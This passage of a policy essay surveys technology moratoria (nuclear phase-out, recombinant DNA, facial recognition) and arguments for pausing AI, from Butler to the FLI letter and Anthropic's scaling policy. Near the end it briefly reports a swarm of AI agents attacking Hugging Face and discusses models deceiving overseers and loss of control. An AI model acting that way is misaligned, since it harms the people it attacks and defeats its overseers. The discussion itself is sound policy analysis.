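Parliament's first compensation law failed in court in 2020. In 2021 the government agreed to pay the companies €2.428 billion, and they dropped all their cases, including an arbitration case that the Swedish utility Vattenfall had brought in Washington. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*. E.ON had sought more than €8 billion, according to DW's *Court rules against Eon's damage claim*. In addition to the money, E.ON gained the right to use its share of the output allowances of two closed reactors.

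After ten years of litigation, the companies had recovered less than a sixth of what they might have claimed. They did best where they could cite a specific government promise. The exit went ahead, and the last reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because of an energy crisis.

### Cambridge: a halt that came before the industry

The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA research before there was much of an industry to object. Scientists had ended their own pause in 1975, and Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for the work. On 7 July 1976 the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the riskier experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976). It later extended the moratorium for another three months while a board of residents with no experience of biology research heard arguments from both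 sides.

The board recommended allowing the research under the federal guidelines, with some extra precautions. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance along these lines, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had wanted a ban, voted for it, as The Harvard Crimson reported. Laboratories had to write a safety manual, submit it to a city committee and train their staff.

Many people feared that the country's strictest local rules would drive companies away. But in October 1980, news leaked that Biogen planned to build a large facility in the city (McKibben 1980, *The Gene-Splicers Return*). Vellucci proposed barring private firms, but not universities, from research at the second-highest level of containment. Biogen still opened its laboratory in 1982, and the mayor attended the ribbon-cutting. When the city accidentally left the DNA rules out of its published bylaws, which made them inactive,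 Biogen asked officials to restore them (MIT, *Beneath the biotech boom*).

A company planning to spend years building a laboratory may well prefer a strict rule it knows to a lenient one that could change after the next public scare. But the ordinance does not fully explain the industry that followed. Biogen's founders included Walter Gilbert of Harvard and Phillip Sharp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), so the company had other reasons to be in Cambridge. According to MIT, some biotechnology firms looked for places with laxer rules, mainly in California.

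### Facial recognition: limits that the sellers set themselves

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's facial recognition software, Rekognition, which matched 28 members of Congress to criminal mug shots. Amazon objected that the testers had used the wrong settings. Two years later, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large sellers announced limits within four days:

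- On 8 June 2020 IBM said it would no longer develop or offer its own facial recognition technology.
- On 10 June Amazon banned police use of Rekognition for one year, to give Congress time to pass rules, as Fortune (2020) reported.
- On 11 June Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a national law grounded in human rights.

These limits probably cost the three companies little, because most police departments bought from lesser-known firms, according to MarketBeat (2021). The companies also stayed involved in politics. Crockford, a campaigner at the ACLU of Massachusetts, accused Microsoft of lobbying to shape the rules while nearly 20 cities were banning their own agencies from using face recognition.

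In May 2021 Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely. Its terms still forbid police to use face comparison in criminal investigations but allow other police uses, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit*. The lawsuit concerns Christopher Gatlin of St. Louis, who spent 17 months in jail after police identified him. He alleges that they used Rekognition. The crime was in December 2020, six months into the moratorium, so if he is right, the moratorium did not stop the search. Amazon says it does not know how the police used the software because it does not look at customers' content without their agreement.

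Microsoft's condition for ending its limit has still not been met, and in 2024 the company also barred American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. In 2023 IBM signed a contract worth about £55 million with the British government for a biometrics system that includes face matching. IBM said this was consistent with its promise. In September 2026 members of Congress reintroduced a bill for a moratorium on federal use of biometric surveillance (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*).

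### Six recurring moves

| Move | Main example | What it achieved | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute the evidence | CFCs | Helped to hold off wider US limits from 1980 to 1987 | Trust, once the evidence hardened |
| Offer a voluntary limit | Facial recognition | Praise, and time to influence the law | Little |
| Prepare a substitute | CFCs | A new market with higher prices | More than $500 million by 1993 |
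| Move elsewhere | GM crops | Continued growth in the Americas | Most of the European seed market |
| Seek one uniform rule | CFCs | Limits on foreign rivals too | Less control over how strict the rule became |
| Claim compensation | German nuclear power | €2.4 billion | Ten years in court and most of the claim |

These companies influenced when the restrictions came, how much they covered and who paid for them, but none prevented restriction altogether. The cases include only products that were restricted, not those whose makers defeated a ban, so we cannot infer from them how often these tactics succeed.

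The order of events also mattered. DuPont asked for an international rule only after the American aerosol ban had hurt it but not its European rivals. A company that already faces strict rules at home has more reason to want them everywhere. This may be the most useful lesson for a government that hopes to turn a national halt into a treaty.

### Reusable chips and the missing substitute

AI companies would be better placed than the German utilities in one respect, because their equipment has other uses. Chips bought to train a new model can run existing models for customers or be rented out for scientific computing, so companies would lose only part of their investment under a ban on large training runs. They could still lose a large part if many of them moved their chips to the same work at once and the price of computing fell. Half-finished data centres would also have fewer uses than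 working ones. A ban that also covered running the strongest models, as Sanders and Casar propose, would increase the losses.

The same flexibility would make compensation harder to win, at least in the United States, where courts rarely order the government to pay owners when a regulation leaves their property with other valuable uses. German judges would probably ask whether the state had encouraged the investment.

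The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of these precedents, but the economics of CFCs were very different from those of AI. DuPont could give up CFCs, which made up 2% of its sales, and charge more for the replacement. OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money from frontier models, and neither sells a safer product that would do everything customers expect of the next generation. Maxwell and Briscoe attribute much of the treaty's success to an alliance between environmentalists and companies that stood to gain from the treaty. Campaigners for a halt on AI would need to find companies that could profit from it, perhaps sellers of specialised systems that the halt would exempt.

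GM crops are a closer precedent on mobility, because an AI developer barred from training models in one country could try to train them in another. Facial recognition is the closest precedent for a pause that a developer imposes on itself. Amazon set the terms and length of its own limit on police use and did not check whether the police obeyed it. Outsiders learned of a possible breach only through a lawsuit.

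## The first arguments for giving up AI, 1863 to 2022

People began to argue for giving up intelligent machines long before anyone could build one. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter signed "Cellarius", the pen name of Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, traced the descent of "mechanical life" from the lever and the pulley, and suggested that machines were evolving much as animals do and would one day rule over people. Butler proposed destroying them all immediately, with "no exceptions made, no quarter shown". He may have been partly joking, according to Integral World.

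Butler added that if people found this impossible, they had already become the machines' servants. He returned to the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose inhabitants destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years. They choose that cutoff after arguing for years about whether to spare a device for pressing laundry.

### Joy's relinquishment and Kurzweil's reply

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the first widely read modern case. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) could make humans an endangered species. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and a large industrial effort, but Joy feared that small groups could use the new technologies with little more than knowledge, and that the products of these technologies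 might copy themselves. He expected computers powerful enough for human-level machine intelligence by about 2030.

Joy proposed what he called relinquishment, in which people would stop developing the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge" (quoted in Danaylov, 2010, *Bill Joy At TED*). His main precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons. This precedent was weaker than he suggested, because the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme. Joy admitted that checking compliance would be hard, and wanted scientists to take an oath like the one doctors take.

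Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, also took the dangers seriously, but in *Promise + Peril* he objected to halting research across whole fields. In MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he described nanotechnology as the result of a trend towards smaller parts in every industry, which many separate projects were pursuing for different reasons. He thought that stopping it would mean stopping technical progress almost everywhere, which only a totalitarian world state could do. A lesser effort, he argued, would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would continue it. He did accept narrow limits, such as a rule against building machines that can copy themselves in the wild.

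Kurzweil's objection is strongest when a technology is spread across many trades and laboratories. Frontier training runs don't fit that description well, and a cap on them is closer to the narrow limits he accepted than to what Joy proposed. His objection applies much better to a ban on AI research, because anyone with a modest computer can do such research.

### Delay as a middle course

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher long based at Oxford, agreed that one group's refusal to develop a technology rarely prevents it forever. His technological completion conjecture holds that people will eventually gain every important basic capability that technology could give them, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. If one country declines to develop something useful, another will probably do so within a few decades or centuries.

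The conjecture does not predict when or in what order technologies will arrive. Bostrom therefore advised governments and funders to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, a policy he called differential technological development. For example, they might fund better vaccines before cheap tools for designing viruses become common. The two kinds of work are harder to separate in AI. Safety was one reason researchers developed ways to make models follow human instructions, and the same methods made chatbots good enough to sell.

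A moratorium is compatible with Bostrom's conjecture, but a permanent ban on superintelligence would have to be an exception to it. The conjecture is also nearly impossible to disprove, because somebody may still develop a technology no matter how long people have left it alone.

By 2022 many of the people most afraid of AI had decided that slowing it down was hopeless. Their usual plan was to build a safe system before someone else built a dangerous one. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that if a machine might destroy humanity, not building it is an obvious option to consider. She complained that her colleagues were willing to attempt extremely hard technical problems but gave up on slowing AI as soon as they saw a political obstacle.

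She pointed out that slowing AI need not mean a worldwide ban. Researchers can decline to work on more capable models, funders can put their money elsewhere, and governments can regulate. She also disputed the comparison with an arms race. In an ordinary arms race, a country is better off with the weapon whatever its rival does. But if the winner's AI would kill the winner too, a country that understands this has a reason to stop even if its rival continues.

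Grace's argument about races depends on what the racers believe. A leader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and expects lasting military superiority if it is avoided may still choose to race. People who agreed with her about the danger also worried about overhang, and about slowing only the developers who were careful enough to listen. These objections apply to particular ways of slowing down and do not show that slowing down is impossible.

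### A moratorium to prevent artificial suffering

Unlike these writers, who worried about what machines might do to people, the German philosopher of mind Thomas Metzinger worried that people might harm machines. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), he called for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Governments could lift the moratorium early or extend it, depending on what scientists learned.

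Metzinger argues that nobody should risk a large increase in suffering without very good reason. Conscious machines could one day greatly outnumber people, so the harm might be enormous and impossible to undo. Scientists cannot estimate the risk, because they have no good theory of consciousness or of suffering outside biology. He also holds that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. Someone who weighs the two equally might accept the risk in the hope that most conscious machines would be happy.

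In Metzinger's account, a system can suffer only if it meets four conditions:

- It has conscious experience.
- It has a conscious model of itself, and so experiences its states as its own.
- Some of those states feel bad, in the sense that it wants them to end.
- It cannot experience those states as mere representations, and so cannot distance itself from them.

If engineers could reliably block any one of these, the system would not suffer. For instance, they might build a machine that always experiences its self-model as only a model. But this could take extra computing power, and *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) doubts that a machine could have the useful functions of pain without any suffering. Metzinger warns that companies may find suffering profitable if it makes their systems learn faster. He also concedes that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering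 might be the first to produce it.

The main reply to Metzinger is that machines are not the kind of thing that can suffer. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that he makes a category error, which means applying a concept to something it cannot fit. If only living creatures can suffer, the moratorium would prevent nothing. But Metzinger claims only that nobody knows whether machines could suffer. To defeat his argument, a critic would have to show that they cannot, and philosophers are far from agreeing on that.

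The moratorium might be easy to avoid, because it covers only developers who aim at consciousness or know they are risking it. A company that sincerely thinks its models can't be conscious could carry on. A compute cap would not solve this problem, since Metzinger sees no necessary link between intelligence and suffering, and a small, simple system might suffer intensely.

### What a year of delay costs

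Delay has a cost of its own if AI would bring great benefits. Suppose that a safe superintelligence would end ordinary mortality as soon as it arrived. Every year of delay would then cost the lives of the people who died that year, about 60 million out of a world population of 8.2 billion:

60 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.7%

Suppose also that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone. Each percentage point of risk then means 82 million expected deaths. If a year of safety research cuts the risk from 10% to 9%, the delay saves more people than die because of it. If the risk falls only to 9.5%, the delay saves about 41 million people, fewer than die because of it. For people alive today, a year's delay therefore saves lives on balance only if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

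It follows that a total risk below 0.7% could not justify even one year's delay on these terms. A risk of 10% could justify at most about 14 years, even if waiting eliminated it completely. The threshold changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Cut in risk needed per year of delay |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7 points |
| The risk starts at 50%, so many of those who die while waiting would have died anyway | 0.4 points |
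| Safe AI has only a 50% chance of ending ordinary mortality | 0.4 points |
| AI adds 20 years to each life, for people who have 40 years left on average | 0.2 points |
| Each year of waiting adds a 0.2% chance of another catastrophe that AI would have prevented | 0.9 points |
| Only the survival of humanity counts, and other dangers threaten it by 0.1% a year | 0.1 points |

The last row leaves out individual deaths because humanity would survive them. Bostrom examined roughly this view in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). He estimated that about 10³⁸ potential human lives are lost for every century of delay in settling the nearby galaxies. However, those galaxies will last for billions of years, so even a very long delay would forfeit only a small part of humanity's potential future, while extinction would forfeit all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify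 a delay of more than 10 million years. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want to maximise total wellbeing, should put safety ahead of speed.

Bostrom's 2003 argument rests on what philosophers call an impersonal view, which gives people who may never exist as much weight as people alive now. On a person-affecting view, only people who exist regardless of what we choose matter, so failing to create a happy person harms nobody. Bostrom noted even then that someone who held this second view would have more reason to hurry.

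### Bostrom's case for a late, short pause

Bostrom (2026) works out that second case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, since 170,000 people die every day without it. If people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would give them 1,400 by lowering their death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, launching it immediately raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If it would add only 20 years, that limit falls to 33%.

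Those figures compare launching now with never launching. To find the best delay, Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a constant fraction each year, and maximises expected years of life:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here t* is the best delay in years, p₀ is the risk today, and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before superintelligence and m₁ after it. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

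Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5%, the constant rate that gives people 40 more years on average. But fewer than 1% of people now die each year, because much of the world's population is young. The difference has a large effect on the result, as a starting risk of 20% shows:

| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Best delay if 2.5% die each year | Best delay if 0.73% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | None |
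| 5% | None | 11 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 12 years |
| 25% | 3.3 years | 7.6 years |
| 70% | 1.9 years | 3 years |

Both columns show, as Bostrom emphasises, that waiting achieves little when safety research is very slow, and that a short wait is enough when research is very fast. A realistic death rate lies between the two, because deaths among people now alive will start near 0.7% a year and rise as they age. For a delay of a few years the lower rate is more accurate, so his basic model probably understates how long people should wait.

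People who care less about the distant future, or who dislike risking their lives, should usually prefer a later launch. Giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier one, since the old and the sick have less time to wait. A medical breakthrough against ageing could justify a delay of decades.

Critics mostly object to what the model leaves out. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom complains that it omits future generations and the question of whether people consent to the gamble. He would require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one reader argued that a few powerful people might use AI to dominate everyone else forever, which could be worse than death. Others pointed out that people want their families and humanity to continue, regardless of how long they expect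 to live themselves.

Bostrom replied that he does not consider the person-affecting view the whole truth, and that governments spend far more on living citizens than on future ones. That fairly describes public budgets, but a government can neglect future generations in its spending and still refuse to gamble with their existence. A parent who would turn down a much longer life that came with a 20% risk of human extinction has not miscalculated.

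Even on the person-affecting view, Bostrom often finds a late pause worthwhile. He expects safety research to go fastest once developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities in every area, but have not yet deployed it widely. They could then test the actual system and use it to help with the research. The best pause at that point would often last months or a few years.

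Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, people might think it pointless and refuse to stop again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move AI work into military laboratories, and a temporary halt might become permanent. He is least worried about a pause in which a leading developer uses up its head start on safety work, because that pause ends by itself when a rival catches up.

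## 2023 to early 2026: the call for a six-month pause and the developers' conditional promises

Until 2023, the people who argued for stopping AI were mainly philosophers and a few researchers who studied its dangers. The argument reached a mass audience through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, that appeared two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. FLI asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None announced a pause. Over the next year, the leading developers instead promised to stop later if their models became dangerous before safeguards were ready. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew the firmest of these promises.

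### What the letter asked for

FLI wanted a verifiable pause that included every major developer. If developers did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them. Work on existing models could continue. FLI also called for new regulators, tracking of large concentrations of computing power, liability for harm and more public money for safety research.

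FLI based its call for a pause on both near and distant dangers: propaganda produced by machines, the automation of fulfilling jobs, and the loss of control over civilisation to nonhuman minds. It said that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide whether to take these risks. It also quoted OpenAI's statement that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems and might have to limit the growth of compute, and argued that this point had come.

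The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI scientists. FLI had consulted both on the text. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Elon Musk also signed. The number of signatures eventually reached 31,810, though pranksters added some false names in the first days. Musk's foundation was a major donor to FLI, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Musk had registered his own AI company that month and announced it in July as xAI.

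Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work the letter cited, told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested a threshold based on training compute. But OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4, so nobody outside the company could have set that threshold exactly.

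### What the laboratories did in those six months

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented on the letter when Fortune (2023) reported on it on 29 March. In April Sam Altman said that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. A pause that spring might therefore have had very little effect on his company. Google, by contrast, announced in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. In July Anthropic released Claude 2 and Meta released Llama 2, and in September Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic.

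The developers did begin to speak more openly about the danger. On 30 May Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as Goudarzi (2023) reported. The statement did not commit them to any action. In July seven American companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release and protect the weights from theft, but did not promise any delay.

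FLI had expected competition to be the obstacle. It believed that the laboratories would welcome a pause but that each feared losing ground, and that a public commitment by all of them would remove this pressure. No developer committed first, and no government tried to make them all pause.

### Objections that it asked too little, or for the wrong thing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who had been warning about superintelligence for two decades, refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the problem. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) argued that getting from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023 had taken more than 60 years, and that making a superhuman system safe could easily take half as long. He also thought that people would have to succeed at the first attempt, because a failure would kill everyone.

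Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, in effect a ban, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would track every specialised chip sold and lower the limit on training compute as methods improved. He wrote that they should also be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country that had not signed the agreement and at some risk of nuclear war.

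That last demand divided people who shared his fears. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many of them write, one reader accepted that the plan made sense for someone who was 99% sure of catastrophe, but put the chance below 20% and called the plan insane on that estimate. Another pointed out that Israel had bombed nuclear sites in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a war. A third replied that neither country had nuclear weapons, while China does. Most of this dispute is about the probability of disaster. The rest is about whether enough countries would join a treaty that its members would enforce by bombing outsiders.

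Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell raised the opposite objection. The letter had cited "Stochastic Parrots", their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. In a statement for Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023), they wrote that FLI was spreading fear of imaginary "digital minds" and ignoring people whom AI companies were already harming. Their examples were workers traumatised by filtering the models' output, artists whose work the companies had taken without payment, and migrants facing automated border surveillance. They added that talk of powerful minds overstates what the companies' products can do and shifts blame from the builders to the machines.

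They wanted regulation instead of a pause. Companies would have to label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and be accountable for what their products do. FLI replied that concern about present harms is compatible with concern about future ones, and listed laws it had supported to address both.

The charge that the letter addressed no present harm is overstated, because it mentioned propaganda, jobs and liability, and the four critics endorsed its call for watermarking. But they were right that the pause itself would not have addressed present harms. Every model already on sale would have stayed on sale, and the workers and artists would have gained nothing from six months without a successor to GPT-4. Disclosing training data, in turn, would not ensure that a company kept control of the model it trains.

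### Italy stops ChatGPT for four weeks

That spring, a regulator halted an AI product for reasons unrelated to the letter. On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' personal data. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users.

On 12 April the regulator published its conditions for lifting the order, in Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023). By the end of the month OpenAI had to:

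- explain on its website how ChatGPT uses personal data, and show Italians the notice before they registered;
- stop claiming that its contract with users entitled it to train on their data, and rely on either consent or "legitimate interest", a ground that European law allows if the company's interest outweighs the intrusion;
- let anyone, including people who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data and have false statements about them corrected or erased;
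- ask users' ages and turn away minors.

ANSA (2023) reported that ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI told the regulator it had added the information and made it easier for people to exercise their rights. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, the company gave all European users a form to keep their chats out of its training data. The regulator still required OpenAI to introduce a proper age-verification system and run a public information campaign.

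In December 2024, long after the halt, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, as ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported. In March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled that order because the regulator lacked jurisdiction, without ruling on whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026).

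This short moratorium worked quickly because the law already existed, OpenAI alone controlled the whole service, and it could meet the conditions in weeks by adding notices and forms. None of the conditions concerned what its models could do, and OpenAI remained free to train the next one. A regulator that required a developer to prove that a model was under human control would be asking for something nobody yet knew how to provide.

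### How large a jump six months would store up

Opponents of the letter often raised the problem of overhang. The size of the jump at the end of a halt depends on how fast training compute is growing and methods are improving. Suppose that the compute in the largest training runs grows 5-fold a year, and that better methods allow developers to get the same result with a third of the compute each year. Both rates are close to common estimates for recent years. Multiplied together, they give the growth in effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra chips:

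5 × 3 = 15-fold a year

Half a year's growth is the square root of that:

√15 ≈ 3.9

If everything accumulates during a six-month halt, the first training run afterwards can therefore use about four times as much effective compute as the last one before it. That is a large step, but developers would have reached the same level by the same date without the halt. The table sets the frontier at the start to 1 and leaves out the time a training run takes.

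| Months since the halt began | No halt | Halt, with full accumulation | Halt, with accumulation at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 3.9 | 1, then 3.9 as the halt ends | 1, then 2.0 as the halt ends |
| 12 | 15 | 15 | 7.6 |

If accumulation continues at full speed during the six-month halt, the jump afterwards cancels the delay and returns development to its earlier trend, but not beyond it. If accumulation continues at half speed, adding three months' worth of growth in six months, the frontier stays three months behind permanently.

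There are several reasons to expect a jump smaller than 3.9-fold. Companies that cannot train larger models have less reason to order chips, and may commit the ones they receive to serving customers. Researchers also learn a lot from large runs, so their methods would probably improve more slowly without them. The jump would be √3, or about 1.7-fold, if only methods improved, and √5, or about 2.2-fold, if only chips accumulated. Developers also tend to increase the size of their runs in stages, because a failed run at a new scale wastes a lot of money.

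Progress would overshoot the trend only if something accumulated faster during the halt than before it. This could happen if laboratories used their idle chips for small experiments. If methods then improved 5-fold a year instead of 3-fold, the jump would be 5-fold, somewhat more than the 3.9-fold growth of an uninterrupted trend. The overhang argument therefore depends on an extra claim about how researchers would spend the halt.

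The remaining objection is that people would skip the intermediate models and lose a chance to notice problems while they were still small. One reader commenting on *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought that progress might partly catch up after a pause, so that powerful AI would arrive later but the critical last stretch would be shorter. This is a modest worry for a six-month pause, since nearly three years had passed between OpenAI's releases of GPT-3 and GPT-4.

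The possible jump grows quickly with the length of the halt. At the same rates, two years of full accumulation would allow a 225-fold jump. A halt that long would also need a plan either to end it gradually, for example with a compute cap that rises in steps, or to limit the supply of chips while it lasts. Yudkowsky's falling limit would similarly offset improvements in methods. If methods improve 3-fold a year, a cap of 10²⁵ operations would have to drop to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two, just to hold capability constant.

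### What would you do with the time?

In 2023, many AI researchers objected that nobody knew how to use a pause. Dario Amodei still thinks they were right about that year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and had little capacity to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. He compares slowing down to study their alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend) with studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

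He argues that this had changed by September 2026. Researchers can see in current models both what goes right and what goes wrong, and in his view an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. In January, according to a reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, he had written that much stronger action would depend on better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". He says his view changed because AI models had begun to speed up AI research that summer and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face in July.

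Some people who fear AI as much as FLI does also thought the letter came too early. Zvi Mowshowitz calls the letter a mistake in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, though he says every important cause overreaches at some point.

But alignment research was only one use of the time, and FLI had emphasized others more. It hoped the laboratories would agree on safety rules and governments would start setting up regulators and audits. It admitted this would take longer than six months. None of that work needed more capable models, and some of it was still unfinished when Amodei wrote. The same goes for protecting a model's weights from theft, which can take a company years.

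The comparison with bacteria also understates the value of the research done at the time. In October 2023 Anthropic's own scientists published a method for picking out meaningful features inside a tiny language model, and by May 2024 they had applied it to one of the company's large commercial models. Weak models were good enough for developing some of the tools that researchers later used to look for deception, although studying them could not have shown how a capable agent deceives its overseers.

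Campaigners put the burden of proof on developers. Holly Elmore of PauseAI told the Future of Life Institute's podcast that developers need time because they do not know how to control what they are building. In her view, someone who cannot say how to make a technology safe has given a reason to wait. Amodei requires a pause to produce something, whereas Elmore requires a developer to show that it is safe to continue. Under Amodei's test, there will also always be some reason to think that next year would be a better time to stop, because models become more informative as they become more capable.

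### Promises to stop if a danger appears

Developers took a position between stopping immediately and simply carrying on, making promises to stop that depended on tests for particular dangers. Anthropic published the first major example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, as the six months that FLI had asked for were ending.

This approach appealed to people who disagreed about the risk. A sceptic can accept a promise to stop if the tests find danger, because he expects them to find none, and someone more worried can see the promise as a first step towards a real halt. Holden Karnofsky, who then worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy and helped to promote such policies, was among the worried. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) disclosed that his wife was Anthropic's president and that he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He saw a risk of more than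 10% that AI would transform the world within a few years. He thought that would be too soon to put sufficient protection in place, and that even decades might not be enough.

Other developers followed with promises of varying firmness.

| Commitment | First version | What sets it off | What the developer promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | A model reaches the next level of danger | Stronger safeguards first, and a pause if they are not ready |
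| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | A "high" or "critical" score for a listed danger | No release while the risk stays high, and no further development while it stays critical |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | A test gives early warning of a "critical capability level" | A response plan, which might put the model on hold |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | May 2024 | A risk that the company has defined as intolerable | In the extreme, not to develop or release the model at all |

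Sixteen companies, including Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Seoul commitments at a summit hosted by South Korea and Britain. The commitments were the closest the industry had come to a common promise to stop, but each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them, and there was no penalty for breaking the commitments. DuPont's 1975 promise to stop making CFCs had similar terms.

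These voluntary documents later served as a foundation for frontier AI rules in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research group in Oxford.

### One trigger, step by step

Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons shows how such a promise works. The company sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the containment levels of biology laboratories. Most of its models up to early 2025 needed only the second level, ASL-2.

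1. The policy names a threshold. Here it is a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
2. Anthropic tests new models at set intervals. Under the 2023 policy the tests were supposed to leave a buffer, so that even a model with six times as much effective compute would stay below the threshold. At a growth rate of 15-fold a year, that would give about eight months' warning.
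3. If a model reaches the threshold, or if the company cannot rule out that it has, Anthropic must meet the ASL-3 standards. One covers security against theft of the weights. The other covers misuse, with checks on who gets access, software that screens questions and answers as they pass, later monitoring of conversations, and a rapid response when somebody finds a way round the controls.
4. If the safeguards are ready, development and release go ahead. If they are not, the original policy required a pause.

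Anthropic reached the third step in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution and released the model on schedule. The policy had apparently achieved its aim of making the company build the safeguards in advance so that it would never need to pause.

The episode also shows how much control the developer keeps over its promises. Eight days before the release, Anthropic changed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders, according to the company's log of its policy (Anthropic, 2026). The company describes the revision as minor, and it may have been, but a promise is weaker when the company that made it can change the terms just before they apply.

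The tests were less exact than the steps suggest. In its first review, in October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and had not designed the tests in one area to establish the six-fold buffer. It said it could not yet predict the buffer with confidence, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. None of these lapses did any known harm. The difficulty was more serious by February 2026, when the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

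### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Two weeks later, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stricter safety requirements are now in the second group, as recommendations that Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

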